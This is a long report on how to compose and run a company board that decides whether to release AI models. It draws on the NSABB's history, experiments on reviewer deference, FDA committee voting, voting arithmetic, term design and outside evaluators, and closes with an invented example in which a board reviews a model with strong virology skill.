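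NSABB (2016) describes the draft report that the board met to finalise in May 2016. The drafters concluded that most gain-of-function studies needed no additional oversight. The exceptions were a small group of studies likely to produce a pathogen that would both spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill or kill them. The drafters recommended that experts from several fields give these studies an extra review before the government funded them, and that supervision continue afterwards. They also said that some studies should never go ahead because their benefits couldn't justify the risk.

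The drafters chose eight principles that reviewers could apply to new cases, rather than a list of banned experiments. One principle was that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well. Principles can cover dangers that a list omits, but reviewers at different institutions might apply them inconsistently, as ethics boards do with their own rules. The board therefore discussed collecting information about each institution's decisions and sharing it with the others.

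Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, speaking as a member of the public, said the draft didn't fit well with the company's findings on experiments that help viruses evade immunity. A colleague pointed out that many researchers had stopped work because they weren't sure whether the funding pause applied to them. If Casagrande was right, the board may have given too little weight to a hazard that its own advisers had studied. If some of the stopped work was harmless, the pause had the same effect as a false veto.

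The board's work before and after 2014 is hard to compare because its task changed. The earlier members had to decide whether two finished studies should be published, while the later ones had to design a policy for funding future research. The later board also knew about the laboratory accidents and had far more analysis to draw on. Nobody can tell how strict a report the 11 members who left would have written. The case shows that a board can lose nearly half its members and still produce detailed work within two years, at least when the others stay and it has expert support.

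Adding new members didn't stop the board from going long periods without meeting. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists no meetings between May 2017 and January 2020, a longer gap than the one that had upset Relman. Under the board's charter, a government official calls the meetings and approves the agenda, so members can't decide for themselves to investigate a hazard that worries them. They also don't make the final decisions on policy. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* has since gone further than the 2016 draft by prohibiting federal funding for gain-of-function research that it classes as dangerous.

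The charter now provides for overlapping terms of up to four years. But members may still stay on after their terms end until the government appoints a successor, so the 2014 backlog could happen again. The board is currently short of members, and the NIH lists only five people for up to 25 voting seats. The board's current task is to advise on AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

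## How a panel turns its members' opinions into one verdict

A board can replace half its members and still reach the same verdicts. The newcomers may defer to the veterans who remain, or the voting rule may let the veterans outvote them. A new member's worry about an unfamiliar hazard changes the verdict only if the member still holds it after the discussion and is not outvoted.

### Who changes their mind

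Deference is hard to detect in an ordinary meeting, because a reviewer who adopts a colleague's view may have been persuaded by a good argument. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing reviewers opinions without supporting arguments.

Researchers recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to score 47 short proposals for using data analysis to solve health problems. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers. The researchers chose at random whether the range would be above or below the reviewer's own score, unless that score was near one end of the scale. The reviewer could then revise the score. A small control group could also revise their scores but saw nobody else's.

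Reviewers who saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers changed their own in 47% of cases, almost always towards the invented scores and usually by one point. Nobody in the control group changed a score. The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so they had no colleague to please. Whether the other reviewers supposedly came from their own discipline made no difference.

An earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, uses probability theory to work out how much reviewers should change their scores after seeing their colleagues' scores. A reviewer who gave a proposal a 3 and learns that one equally reliable colleague gave it a 7 should move to 5, and should move above 5 if several independent colleagues gave it a 7. By that standard, the reviewers listened too little. More than half the time, they ignored what looked like unanimous disagreement from several colleagues,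 and although they were right to ignore these particular scores, they had no way of knowing that.

The most highly cited tenth of reviewers revised their scores 24 percentage points less often than everyone else, after Teplitskiy and colleagues adjusted for rank, discipline and self-reported confidence. Their first scores were no closer to the average of other people's scores, so they had no obvious reason to trust themselves more. Women revised their scores 13 percentage points more often than men. That gap was widest in fields with few women and disappeared where women made up about 60% of the reviewers.

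If board members see each other's scores and then revise their own, the average will drift towards whoever revises least, even if that person never speaks. On a release board, this could give extra weight to a famous scientist or a co-founder. Below the top tenth, though, a reviewer's standing made little difference in the experiment, so the result applies to eminence more than to seniority in general. The experiment also did not independently measure the proposals' quality. If distinguished people judge better, as they seem to on Italian promotion committees, their reluctance to revise could make the verdict more accurate.

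### Why criticism carries further than praise

Reviewers who had given the worst scores raised them only 24% of the time when other reviewers seemed more impressed, while those who had given the best scores lowered them 64% of the time when others seemed less impressed. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) looked into this difference in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* by adding a second experiment, in which 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals about microbes in the human body, for awards of up to $50,000.

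Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.76 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.45 points after seeing higher ones, compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own. Part of the gap arose because reviewers who had given very high scores could hardly be shown higher ones. Among middling scores, which could go either way, seeing lower scores still had somewhat more influence than seeing higher ones, with an average fall of 0.66 points and an average rise of 0.50 after the researchers adjusted for the original score.

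In the second experiment, reviewers also had to explain how they responded to the other scores. After seeing lower scores, they discussed the proposal itself in 85% of their explanations, often pointing out a weakness they had missed or played down. After seeing higher scores, they did so in 74%, and more of them just said that they were confident in their judgement or wanted to be consistent with the others. Reviewers apparently went back to look for faults after seeing criticism and had less reason to look again after seeing praise. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists take harshness as a sign of expertise and worry about seeming too lenient.

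On a release board, the effect could work for or against release, depending on what members think they are judging. If they are scoring the company's safety case, the critic is whoever objects to release, and one low score might prompt the others to look for flaws in the case. But if they are scoring a junior colleague's warning about an unfamiliar hazard, the critic is whoever doubts the warning, which will tend to lose support as members discuss it. A chair could therefore influence the result just by how they word the question, though no one has tested this on a release board.

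### Voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice when it can't easily decide whether to approve a drug or medical device. Until August 1, 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they went. Since then, they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA made the change because it feared that later voters were copying earlier ones, a behavior economists call herding.

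Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often this had happened. Their model, described in a poster for the paper, has two kinds of voter. "Expressive" voters rely only on their own reading of the evidence, while herd voters also treat the earlier votes as evidence. Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9% of the votes cast in turn went against the voter's own view. The rest of the time, willing followers presumably agreed with the earlier voters anyway or had stronger evidence of their own.

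A voter can reasonably follow others and still deprive the committee of information. Suppose the first two members of a release board vote to approve a model. The third has a mild doubt about an odd test result, but decides that the other two are probably right and approves the model without mentioning it. The fourth hears three approvals and takes them for three separate judgements, although there were only two.

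*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines the transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings between 1999 and 2016 and argues that the discussions before the votes changed as well. Members were unanimous on about 45% of questions under the old system and 26% under the new one, or 32% after adjustment for the kind of product, the committee's make-up and other differences. The researchers also measured how widely each discussion ranged, using software that places words with similar meanings close together. Discussions ranged more widely after the switch, which accounted for about half the fall in unanimity, and the rest could have been due to chance.

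The proposed explanation is that members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting can participate less in the discussion, while those who must vote without hearing them have to find out beforehand what the others know. The transcripts fit this explanation. After the switch, members directed more of their questions to one another, and the quieter members did more of the talking.

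This doesn't rule out herding. On a committee of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question, which is enough to turn a ten-to-one split into a unanimous verdict. The FDA followed 97% of its committees' unanimous recommendations but only 82% of those backed by a non-unanimous majority. If the head of an AI company treats advice the same way, a lone doubter who gives in makes the board look more certain than it is and its advice more likely to be followed.

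The committees' advice also seems to have improved:

| Later trouble with drugs that the committee recommended and the FDA approved | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Left the market because of safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Had no top-level safety warning at first, but needed one later | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so they hadn't just become stricter. But every committee switched on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around the same time. Newer drugs had also had less time to show problems. When the researchers allowed for that, the drop in new warnings remained, but the drop in withdrawals was no longer distinguishable from chance. They couldn't count good drugs that a committee had wrongly advised against, because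 those rarely reach the market.

One of the study's smaller results counts in favour of long-serving members. Committees whose members had attended more meetings together covered a wider range of subjects, perhaps because people share unusual ideas more readily with colleagues they know. But Katz found that engineering teams talked less once their members had worked together for years. FDA advisers meet only occasionally, so they may take longer to run out of things to tell each other than people who share a laboratory.

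Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. When the panel split, members whose seats put them later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. The first speakers may have set the terms of the discussion and won over the undecided. However, an experiment on discussions between peer reviewers found no sign of herding. Boudreau, who also worked on the medical-school grant competition, reviewed the randomised experiments on peer review and concluded that research on cause and effect is limited.

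Members of FDA committees are outsiders with little influence over each other's careers. On a release board, a junior member may have to disagree with someone who influences their next promotion. Keeping votes hidden until everyone has voted could therefore matter more on a release board, although it would do little for a member whose reasons for objecting are revealed right afterward.

### How much safety researchers agree

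Reviewers' opinions can be very noisy even when they form them separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports some of the few figures on how much AI safety researchers agree with one another. Its main aim was to test whether AI models can judge research ideas, but this first required reliable human judgements for comparison.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't heard that person's discussion, so any extra agreement couldn't come from two partners giving in to each other.

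Before discussion, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among researchers who reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before the discussion to 68% after it. Baig and colleagues then kept only the confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, they estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

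So even the 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Recordings of the discussions help explain the remaining disagreements. In about a third of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, both people found the text confusing, or one of them didn't know about earlier work. More time and better writing might fix those. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave, or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A release board faces both kinds of disagreement, and reading the safety report more slowly will settle only the first kind.

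The study is small, and choosing research projects is different from deciding whether to release a model. A reader who commented on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Members of a release board should have much longer, as well as test results.

Agreement doesn't show that anyone is right, either. Suppose that two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate. They will agree 77% of the time whether each is right 87% of the time or wrong 87% of the time. If their mistakes aren't independent, they could agree on every answer and always be wrong. Nobody knows which of the research proposals would have worked, just as nobody on a release board knows whether the unfamiliar hazard is real.

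### How many opinions a board is worth

Averaging several people's scores reduces noise, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. It works less well when people make the same mistakes. If *n* members are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their scores is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent opinions. When *r* is 0, each member's errors are unrelated to everyone else's, and seven members are worth seven opinions. When *r* is 1, they all make the same errors, and seven members are worth one.

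| Correlation between members' errors | What seven members are worth | The most that any number of members can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The formula comes from setting the variances of two averages equal and solving for *m*. If each member's error has a variance of *v*, the average of *m* independent scores has a variance of *v* / *m*, and the average of *n* correlated scores has a variance of *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1 / *r*, which is why the last column has limits. At a correlation of 0.6, the average of two independent scores varies less than the average of a hundred correlated ones.

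Some empirical evidence supports the mathematics. The draft by Teplitskiy and colleagues cites a study of economic forecasts in which averages across economists from different schools of thought were more accurate than averages across economists with similar backgrounds. On a release board, errors might be correlated because members trained in the same field, read the same staff summary or, as Katz suspected of long-established teams, came to prefer people who shared their views.

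A board can't easily estimate its own *r*, the correlation between its members' errors, because identifying errors requires knowing the right answers. The board can't use the correlation between scores instead, because members' scores should agree when they are all correct. A company could estimate *r* only for questions that are later answered, such as whether a safeguard held up. Even then, reviewers who make different mistakes about safeguards may still make the same mistake about an unfamiliar harm.

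Deference can hide disagreement among reviewers. Lane and colleagues looked at cases where the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real opinions. Seeing these scores reduced the spread in both experiments, even though reviewers had learned nothing new about the proposals except other people's opinions. A chair who saw only the revised scores might mistake the narrower spread for stronger evidence.

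### How many people it takes to stop a release

Averages suit a board that gives scores, but many boards end with a vote. Suppose two boards have seven members each, and each member has a 30% chance of spotting a hidden hazard in a model and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. On the first board, all the members judge independently. On the second, five members think so much alike that they always reach the same verdict, while the other two judge independently.

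| Objections needed to stop a release | Hazards caught, independent board | Hazards caught, board with a bloc | Safe releases blocked, independent board | Safe releases blocked, board with a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| Two | 67% | 36% | 4% | 5% |
| Four (a majority) | 13% | 30% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Variety is a large advantage when one objection is enough. The independent board fails only if all seven members miss the hazard, which has a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8%. The board with a bloc has in effect only three chances to notice the hazard, so it fails 34% of the time.

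Under majority rule, independence becomes a disadvantage for catching this hazard. The independent board catches it only if at least four members separately notice something that most people would miss, which happens 13% of the time. The bloc has enough votes to decide alone, so its board catches the hazard whenever the bloc does, which is 30% of the time. A company that lets the majority decide would therefore do worse on this hazard with seven people from very different backgrounds than with a board that includes five near-copies.

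The pattern reverses for hazards that are easy to see. If each member has a 70% chance of spotting the hazard, majority rule catches it 87% of the time on the independent board and 70% of the time on the other board. Varied membership helps with easy-to-see hazards under either rule, but it helps with hard-to-see hazards only if a minority has the power to act. A single member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have that power.

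These figures leave out discussion, which could matter more than the rule. Suppose that when only one to three members of the independent board spot the hazard, they persuade enough colleagues half the time. Majority rule would then catch it 52% of the time instead of 13%. That success rate may be realistic for a flaw that a member can demonstrate by rerunning a test. It seems optimistic for a novel risk that nobody knows how to test, particularly if the person who needs convincing is the most eminent member and so the least likely to change their mind.

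If every member had a veto, the independent board would also block 30% of safe releases. Requiring two objections cuts that to 4%, but lets through a quarter of the hazards that a single veto would have stopped. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a needless delay. Members might also behave differently if a single objection could stop a launch. Some would check their evidence more carefully before objecting, which would reduce false alarms, while others might keep a vague worry to themselves to avoid being the only person holding up the launch.

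## Ways to compose a release board

Whatever its voting rule, a board catches a hazard only if some member notices it and is willing to object. Both depend on who sits on the board and who can remove its members. The table compares five ways to fill seven seats. Its entries are judgements based on studies of other bodies, because nobody seems to have tested these boards against each other.

| Board | Problem it addresses | Cost in knowledge | Cost in secrecy | Cost in speed | False vetoes |
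|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider board: seven long-serving employees | Lost experience | Few outside views | Lowest | Lowest | Few, apart from outdated restrictions |
| One-year board: seven people whose terms the chief executive can renew | Weak or entrenched members | Depends on how many return | Low | Low | Few, if members fear for their seats |
| Mixed board: three insiders, two newcomers and two outsiders on staggered terms | Shared blind spots | Some members are always learning | Two outsiders see every case | Moderate | Moderate |
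| Two-stage board: seven insiders, plus an outside panel for cases without precedent | Misleading precedents | The panel has to learn each case from scratch | Outsiders see only some cases | High, but only for those cases | Mostly in those cases |
| Lottery board: seven people drawn from a qualified pool | Hand-picked members | Varies with the draw | The whole pool needs clearance | High, because each draw brings new people | Varies with the draw |

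### Insiders on long or short terms

Members of an insider board know which tests have misled the company before. They already have access to its confidential information, so they can start work at once. The evidence that such knowledge helps is fairly good, though it comes from other fields. Specialists seem to find more faults in grant proposals, and more experienced audit teams recorded more violations in factories.

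The evidence that long service makes a board worse, such as Katz's comparison of engineering teams, is limited. A bigger worry is that people with similar careers will make the same mistakes. An insider board would probably block few safe releases, but a board that missed every problem would too, so this wouldn't show that the insiders catch unsafe ones.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that management can also disband an internal board whenever it likes, and that the board's members have little protection if they recommend something unpopular.

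The one-year board closely resembles OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A chief executive can use the annual renewals to drop reviewers who do poor work, or to bring in a virologist soon after models become good at virology. The chief executive can also use them to drop reviewers who object too often. There is little evidence on how much the need for renewal would affect a release board's decisions. At the Bank of England, Hansen and McMahon found that members' votes didn't change noticeably towards the end of a term, so the hope of another term may not always sway people.

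### Boards that bring in new people

Reserved seats on a mixed board stop the company from filling every vacancy with another veteran. These seats should also go to people from different professions, since accounting-board members' proposals were more strongly linked to their earlier careers than to their length of service.

The newcomers need to be chosen carefully. The novices who wrote good reviews at a machine-learning conference had passed a trial and could consult a senior researcher. Newcomers may also be alarmed by ordinary test results and veto safe releases. Schuett and colleagues expect people with diverse perspectives to be more likely to identify unprecedented risks. That is plausible, but the evidence supports individual parts of the mixed board, not the whole design.

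A two-stage board uses outsiders more sparingly. Suppose a company releases 20 models a year and outsiders add five working days to each review they join. If they joined every review, they would delay releases by a total of 100 working days. If outsiders judged only two cases without precedent, and added 15 days to each because they had to start from scratch, the total delay would be 30 days.

The weakness is that insiders decide which cases have no precedent. If they wrongly believe that a new model resembles an old one, the outside panel will never see it. Any single member should therefore be able to refer a case because, judging by the earlier voting figures, one of seven independent members will often notice what a majority misses. There is also little evidence that outsiders handle novelty better. In the medical school's grant competition, evaluators from distant fields seemed to mark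 down very novel proposals about as much as specialists did.

Choosing board members by lottery prevents the chief executive from picking agreeable ones, provided that someone else controls the pool. The Internet Engineering Task Force uses a lottery only to select the people who choose its leaders. Italy's promotion committees are a closer example, because the professors drawn by lot decide the cases themselves. These committees show that a lottery is feasible, but not that it works better than appointment, and how strict they were depended partly on who was drawn.

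A random draw can also leave the board without necessary expertise. If a pool of 30 people includes six virologists, a randomly drawn board of seven will have no virologist 17% of the time. The company could avoid this by filling one seat with a draw from the virologists alone.

Someone still has to decide who belongs in the pool. For a US board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people from which the president can nominate members, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Expertise in the dangers of AI is harder to define. The paper cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. How well they knew these ideas strongly predicted how they saw the risks, so testing candidates on them would affect the pool's opinions as well as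 its knowledge.

### The arithmetic of terms

If seven members serve staggered three-year terms, two seats come up in each of two years and three in the next, an average of 2.3 a year. If nobody serves twice, members' time on the board is spread evenly between zero and three years, so the average member has served 1.5 years and a third have served less than one.

| Arrangement | Seats that change hands each year | Average time served so far | Share of members in their first year |
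|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered three-year terms, served once | 2.3 | 1.5 years | A third |
| The same terms, with half the members staying for a second | 1.6 | 2.5 years | 22% |
| The same terms, with everyone serving two | 1.2 | 3 years | A sixth |
| The whole board replaced every three years | None for three years, then seven | Rises from 0 to 3 years | Everyone in the first year, then nobody |

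Over three years, members of the board that changes all at once average 1.5 years of service, the same as members of the staggered board on single terms. But on the day after it changes, none of its members has reviewed a model as part of that board. On the staggered board, four or five people stay through every change and can explain earlier decisions to new members.

There is a slight case for allowing some second terms. If half the members stay on, average tenure is 2.5 years, which is within the range where Katz's engineering teams did best. With single terms only, average tenure is at the edge of the range where new teams did worse. This comparison is only a rough guide, because release reviewers may learn their work faster or slower than engineers.

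Even if members served two full terms, nobody on the board after six years would have taken part in its earliest decisions, although the models it approved then might still be in use.

### Why the power to reappoint matters

A reviewer who serves one five-year term and a reviewer who serves five one-year terms leave with the same tenure, but the second has needed somebody's approval four times to keep the seat.

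The second reviewer can therefore lose much more by objecting. Suppose members of a board with one-year terms usually have a 90% chance of renewal each year. A member who never upsets anyone can expect to serve nine more years after the current term. If a prominent objection lowers the next chance of renewal to 60%, that expected service falls by three years, to six.

On a board with three-year terms renewable once, the same drop in the chance of renewal, from 90% to 60%, would shorten a first-term member's expected service by 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 years. It would not affect second-term members, because they cannot be renewed again. If everyone served two terms, about half the members at any time would be in their second term.

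The power to reappoint also determines how quickly a chief executive can take control of a board. If all seven members serve one-year terms, the chief executive can replace a majority within a year. If the terms are three years and staggered, replacing four members takes two annual rounds of appointments. If the chief executive fills only the three insider seats on a mixed board, those appointees can never form a majority by themselves.

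Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, and that nobody lose a seat because of how they decided a case. If terms are short, a chief executive can get around such a rule by not reappointing a member.

The board could instead choose its later members, which Schuett and colleagues think would make it more independent. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram, has a committee of its own members that recommends renewals. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. But such a board may keep choosing people who agree with it.

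Fixed terms can't fully protect board members who are employees. A chief executive who can't remove a vice-president from the board may still decide her salary and promotion. Outside members have less to lose at the company, though some may hope to work there later.

### Procedures the members need

Before any discussion, members should write down a score, their reasons for it, the past release they think is most similar, and what evidence would change their minds. The chair should keep these first answers so that later agreement doesn't hide early doubts. Of the procedures described here, this one has the best support, which comes from the experiments with invented scores and the FDA's change to simultaneous voting. Its main drawback is the time it takes.

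Junior members could then speak first, before an eminent colleague frames the discussion. The evidence for this is weaker, because studies of speaking order and herding have conflicting results.

Speaking first can also expose a junior member to retaliation. For safety disputes, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where complaints go to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. A representative could speak for the objector, who would stay anonymous and could appeal. On a board of seven, colleagues might easily guess who had objected, so anonymity would probably protect board members less than other employees.

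A minority also needs some power to act. The rules could let any two members demand a ten-day delay and a second review. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier voting example, a company with 20 safe releases a year would then have about one needless delay a year, compared with about six if a single member could demand a delay. A lone objector could instead have the right to one extra test while the review continues.

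Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee, including junior staff, halt a model's training at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and extending it would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that somebody could use this power for sabotage. A milder version would let employees request a pause and have specialists review the request quickly, but this might be too slow if the danger were real.

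The board also has to decide what happens when it can't agree. Schuett and colleagues warn that a very high voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction. On a release board, the effect depends on whether members are voting to stop a model or to approve it. If stopping a model takes five votes out of seven, a divided board will release it, but if approval takes five, three members can hold it back. Hastings-Woodhouse favours the more cautious rule for decisions that may be irreversible and a simple majority for the rest.

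Every precedent should have a written reason and an expiry date. A board that spends half an hour a year checking each of 40 precedents needs 20 hours a year. Near a deadline, though, members might renew them all without thinking.

Part-time members will struggle to do such checks without their own staff. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold information from a board, delay it or bury it in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. They advise comparing several sources, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. Two analysts who answered only to the board could rerun important tests and choose which earlier models to compare with the new one.

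Funding also affects a board's independence. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. The board is expensive, with a budget of about $20 million a year. Permanent staff can also take over the role of veteran members, as the administrators of some ethics boards do, and keep applying old precedents after the members have left.

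Finally, members who leave should write a handover note recording which worries they couldn't prove, whose assurances they doubted and which decisions they would reopen. Successors can't easily check a predecessor's impressions, as the loans in India showed, but with a note they would at least know where to look. Members may not write candidly about their colleagues, though.

### What others have proposed

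Schuett and colleagues list options for composing a board rather than recommending one kind for every company, and they warn that choosing the wrong members can destroy a board. Google closed an advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but also left the board without most of its experience.

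Advisory boards and boards with a veto may need different members. Managers may take senior members more seriously, which matters most when a board can only give advice. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. A board with a veto depends less on its members' prestige, so it could include more junior people.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal concerns a hypothetical single AI project run by the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse major steps. The teams building a model would have to convince the board that it was safe before training began, and again before anyone used it inside the project. The board would have much more power than the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on nuclear policy, who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse's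 report draws on interviews with experts, not on a trial of such a board. A private company would lack the legal basis for such a board and would still have to worry about competitors.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing an independent team inside each AI company. The team could stop a release, and the person holding that power would not report to the chief executive. The company would record each important decision, including who made it and who objected, but the public version would leave out objectors' names. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of releases stopped. A board that never stopped a release may have been useless, or it may have persuaded staff to fix every problem beforehand.

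Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose an outside body of five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No AI company under judgement could have a seat, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the body would need at least five funders. These rules would suit a release board, but they designed them for a body that judges companies' public accounts of who is in control, not the models themselves. The proposal leaves open who would appoint the members and whether they could serve twice, and their independence may depend on the answers.

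They argue for both bodies largely by comparison with bank supervision and other old institutions, and they present these comparisons as illustrations, not as evidence. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, and they disclose this interest.

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access to the company similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. These evaluators investigate and report but don't vote on releases, so they are closer to a board's staff than to its members. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives little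 weight to their findings.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure that they have funding and access. This could eventually produce the pool of qualified outside reviewers that a lottery needs.

Outsiders can also pressure companies by grading their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 25% on one measure because its board has no committee dedicated to overseeing risk decisions. A company could raise that grade by creating a committee, even if the members it chose would not notice more hazards.

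### The case against outsiders

Outsiders may know too little about a company to judge its models well. Schuett and colleagues expect an external board to take longer than an internal one to get information and understand how the company works. An external board that served several companies could gain more experience, but its members might carry one company's secrets to another.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for limiting leaks. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know the details, and they refer to the model by a codename. But under such rules, a reviewer who can't discuss a strange result with a knowledgeable colleague may misread it.

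Adding a few outsiders may only slightly increase the risk of leaks at a company that already shares secrets widely among its staff. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, so two outside reviewers would add no more than 1% to the number of readers. But outsiders might use less secure computers or have ties to competitors, so counting readers could understate the risk.

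Dependence on the company is harder to remove. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that outside supervisors would need a company's help to obtain and understand its information. They also note that the people able to do the work have often worked for an AI company, or will later. They recommend a waiting period before a supervisor can work for the company. For example, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire reportedly refused.

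Outsiders may also see important evidence but be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removals, but readers couldn't check the reasoning for themselves.

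A seat on a release board would solve part of this problem, because a member can use secret evidence when voting without publishing it, provided the company shares that evidence with them. Even a member with full access might struggle to interpret it. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together.

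At OpenAI, Apollo Research has negotiated a right to explain the limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. An outside board member should have a similar right to tell the directors when missing information prevented a judgement. Otherwise the company could present the outsider's vote as approval of evidence they never saw.

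### A worked example

The following procedure is an untested proposal, and the case is invented. It uses a mixed board to keep some experienced members without relying on insiders alone to notice that a case is new. Members serve staggered three-year terms and can serve a second term if the other members agree. The chief executive chooses candidates for the three insider seats but has no part in renewals. Outside trustees fill the other four seats.

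Helen Marsh and two long-serving safety researchers hold the insider seats. The newcomers are a recently trained virologist and a young software engineer. The outsiders are a teacher of laboratory skills and a retired aviation inspector. The company wants to release a model with unusual skill in virology.

A junior tester asked 80 beginners to practise harmless laboratory procedures for a week, half with the new model and half with the company's current one. The tester then took both models away and asked everyone to complete a harmless imitation of one step in making a dangerous virus. Twelve of the 40 who had used the new model succeeded, compared with four of the 40 who had used the current one.

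The company previously tested only what people could do with a model's help. Nobody in that test requested anything forbidden, so the filters stopped nothing. The release team argues that the new model is safe because its filters are stronger than the current model's.

The tester refers the result to the board's two analysts, who search the file of past decisions. They find no case in which the danger came from what users remembered after the model was gone, so they mark the release as having no close precedent. Any board member acting alone could also have marked it this way.

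**First opinions.** Each member separately estimates the chance that an unrestricted release would cause severe harm. The company will accept a chance of at most 1%. The virologist writes 3%, the laboratory teacher 2%, and the other five less than 1%. Marsh writes 0.2% and names the previous release as the closest case because it had similar filters.

**Discussion.** The virologist speaks first and explains that beginners usually fail at this step even after much longer practice. One of the veteran researchers wonders if the result was luck. If the two models taught equally well, a gap this large would still appear about 5% of the time. The other veteran remembers a similar exercise from two years ago in which users learned almost nothing from an older model. Nobody had put that exercise in the file, because it had seemed unimportant.

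**Delay.** A majority would still approve the release, but the virologist and the teacher use their right to a ten-day delay and a second review. The analysts repeat the exercise with 120 new volunteers. Seventeen of the 60 who use the new model succeed, compared with six of the 60 who use the current one. An outside biosecurity group confirms that the step is a real obstacle for beginners but says several others would remain.

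**Verdict.** Members write new estimates before they meet again. Marsh raises hers to 1.5% because the filters she had relied on check individual requests and can't detect someone building a skill over a week. Approval needs five of the seven votes, since the company can't make users forget what they have learned. Only two members vote for an unrestricted release. Six vote to release the model without detailed coaching in hands-on virology and to give verified laboratories the full version. The seventh, one of the veterans, thinks the restriction is unnecessary and writes a dissent.

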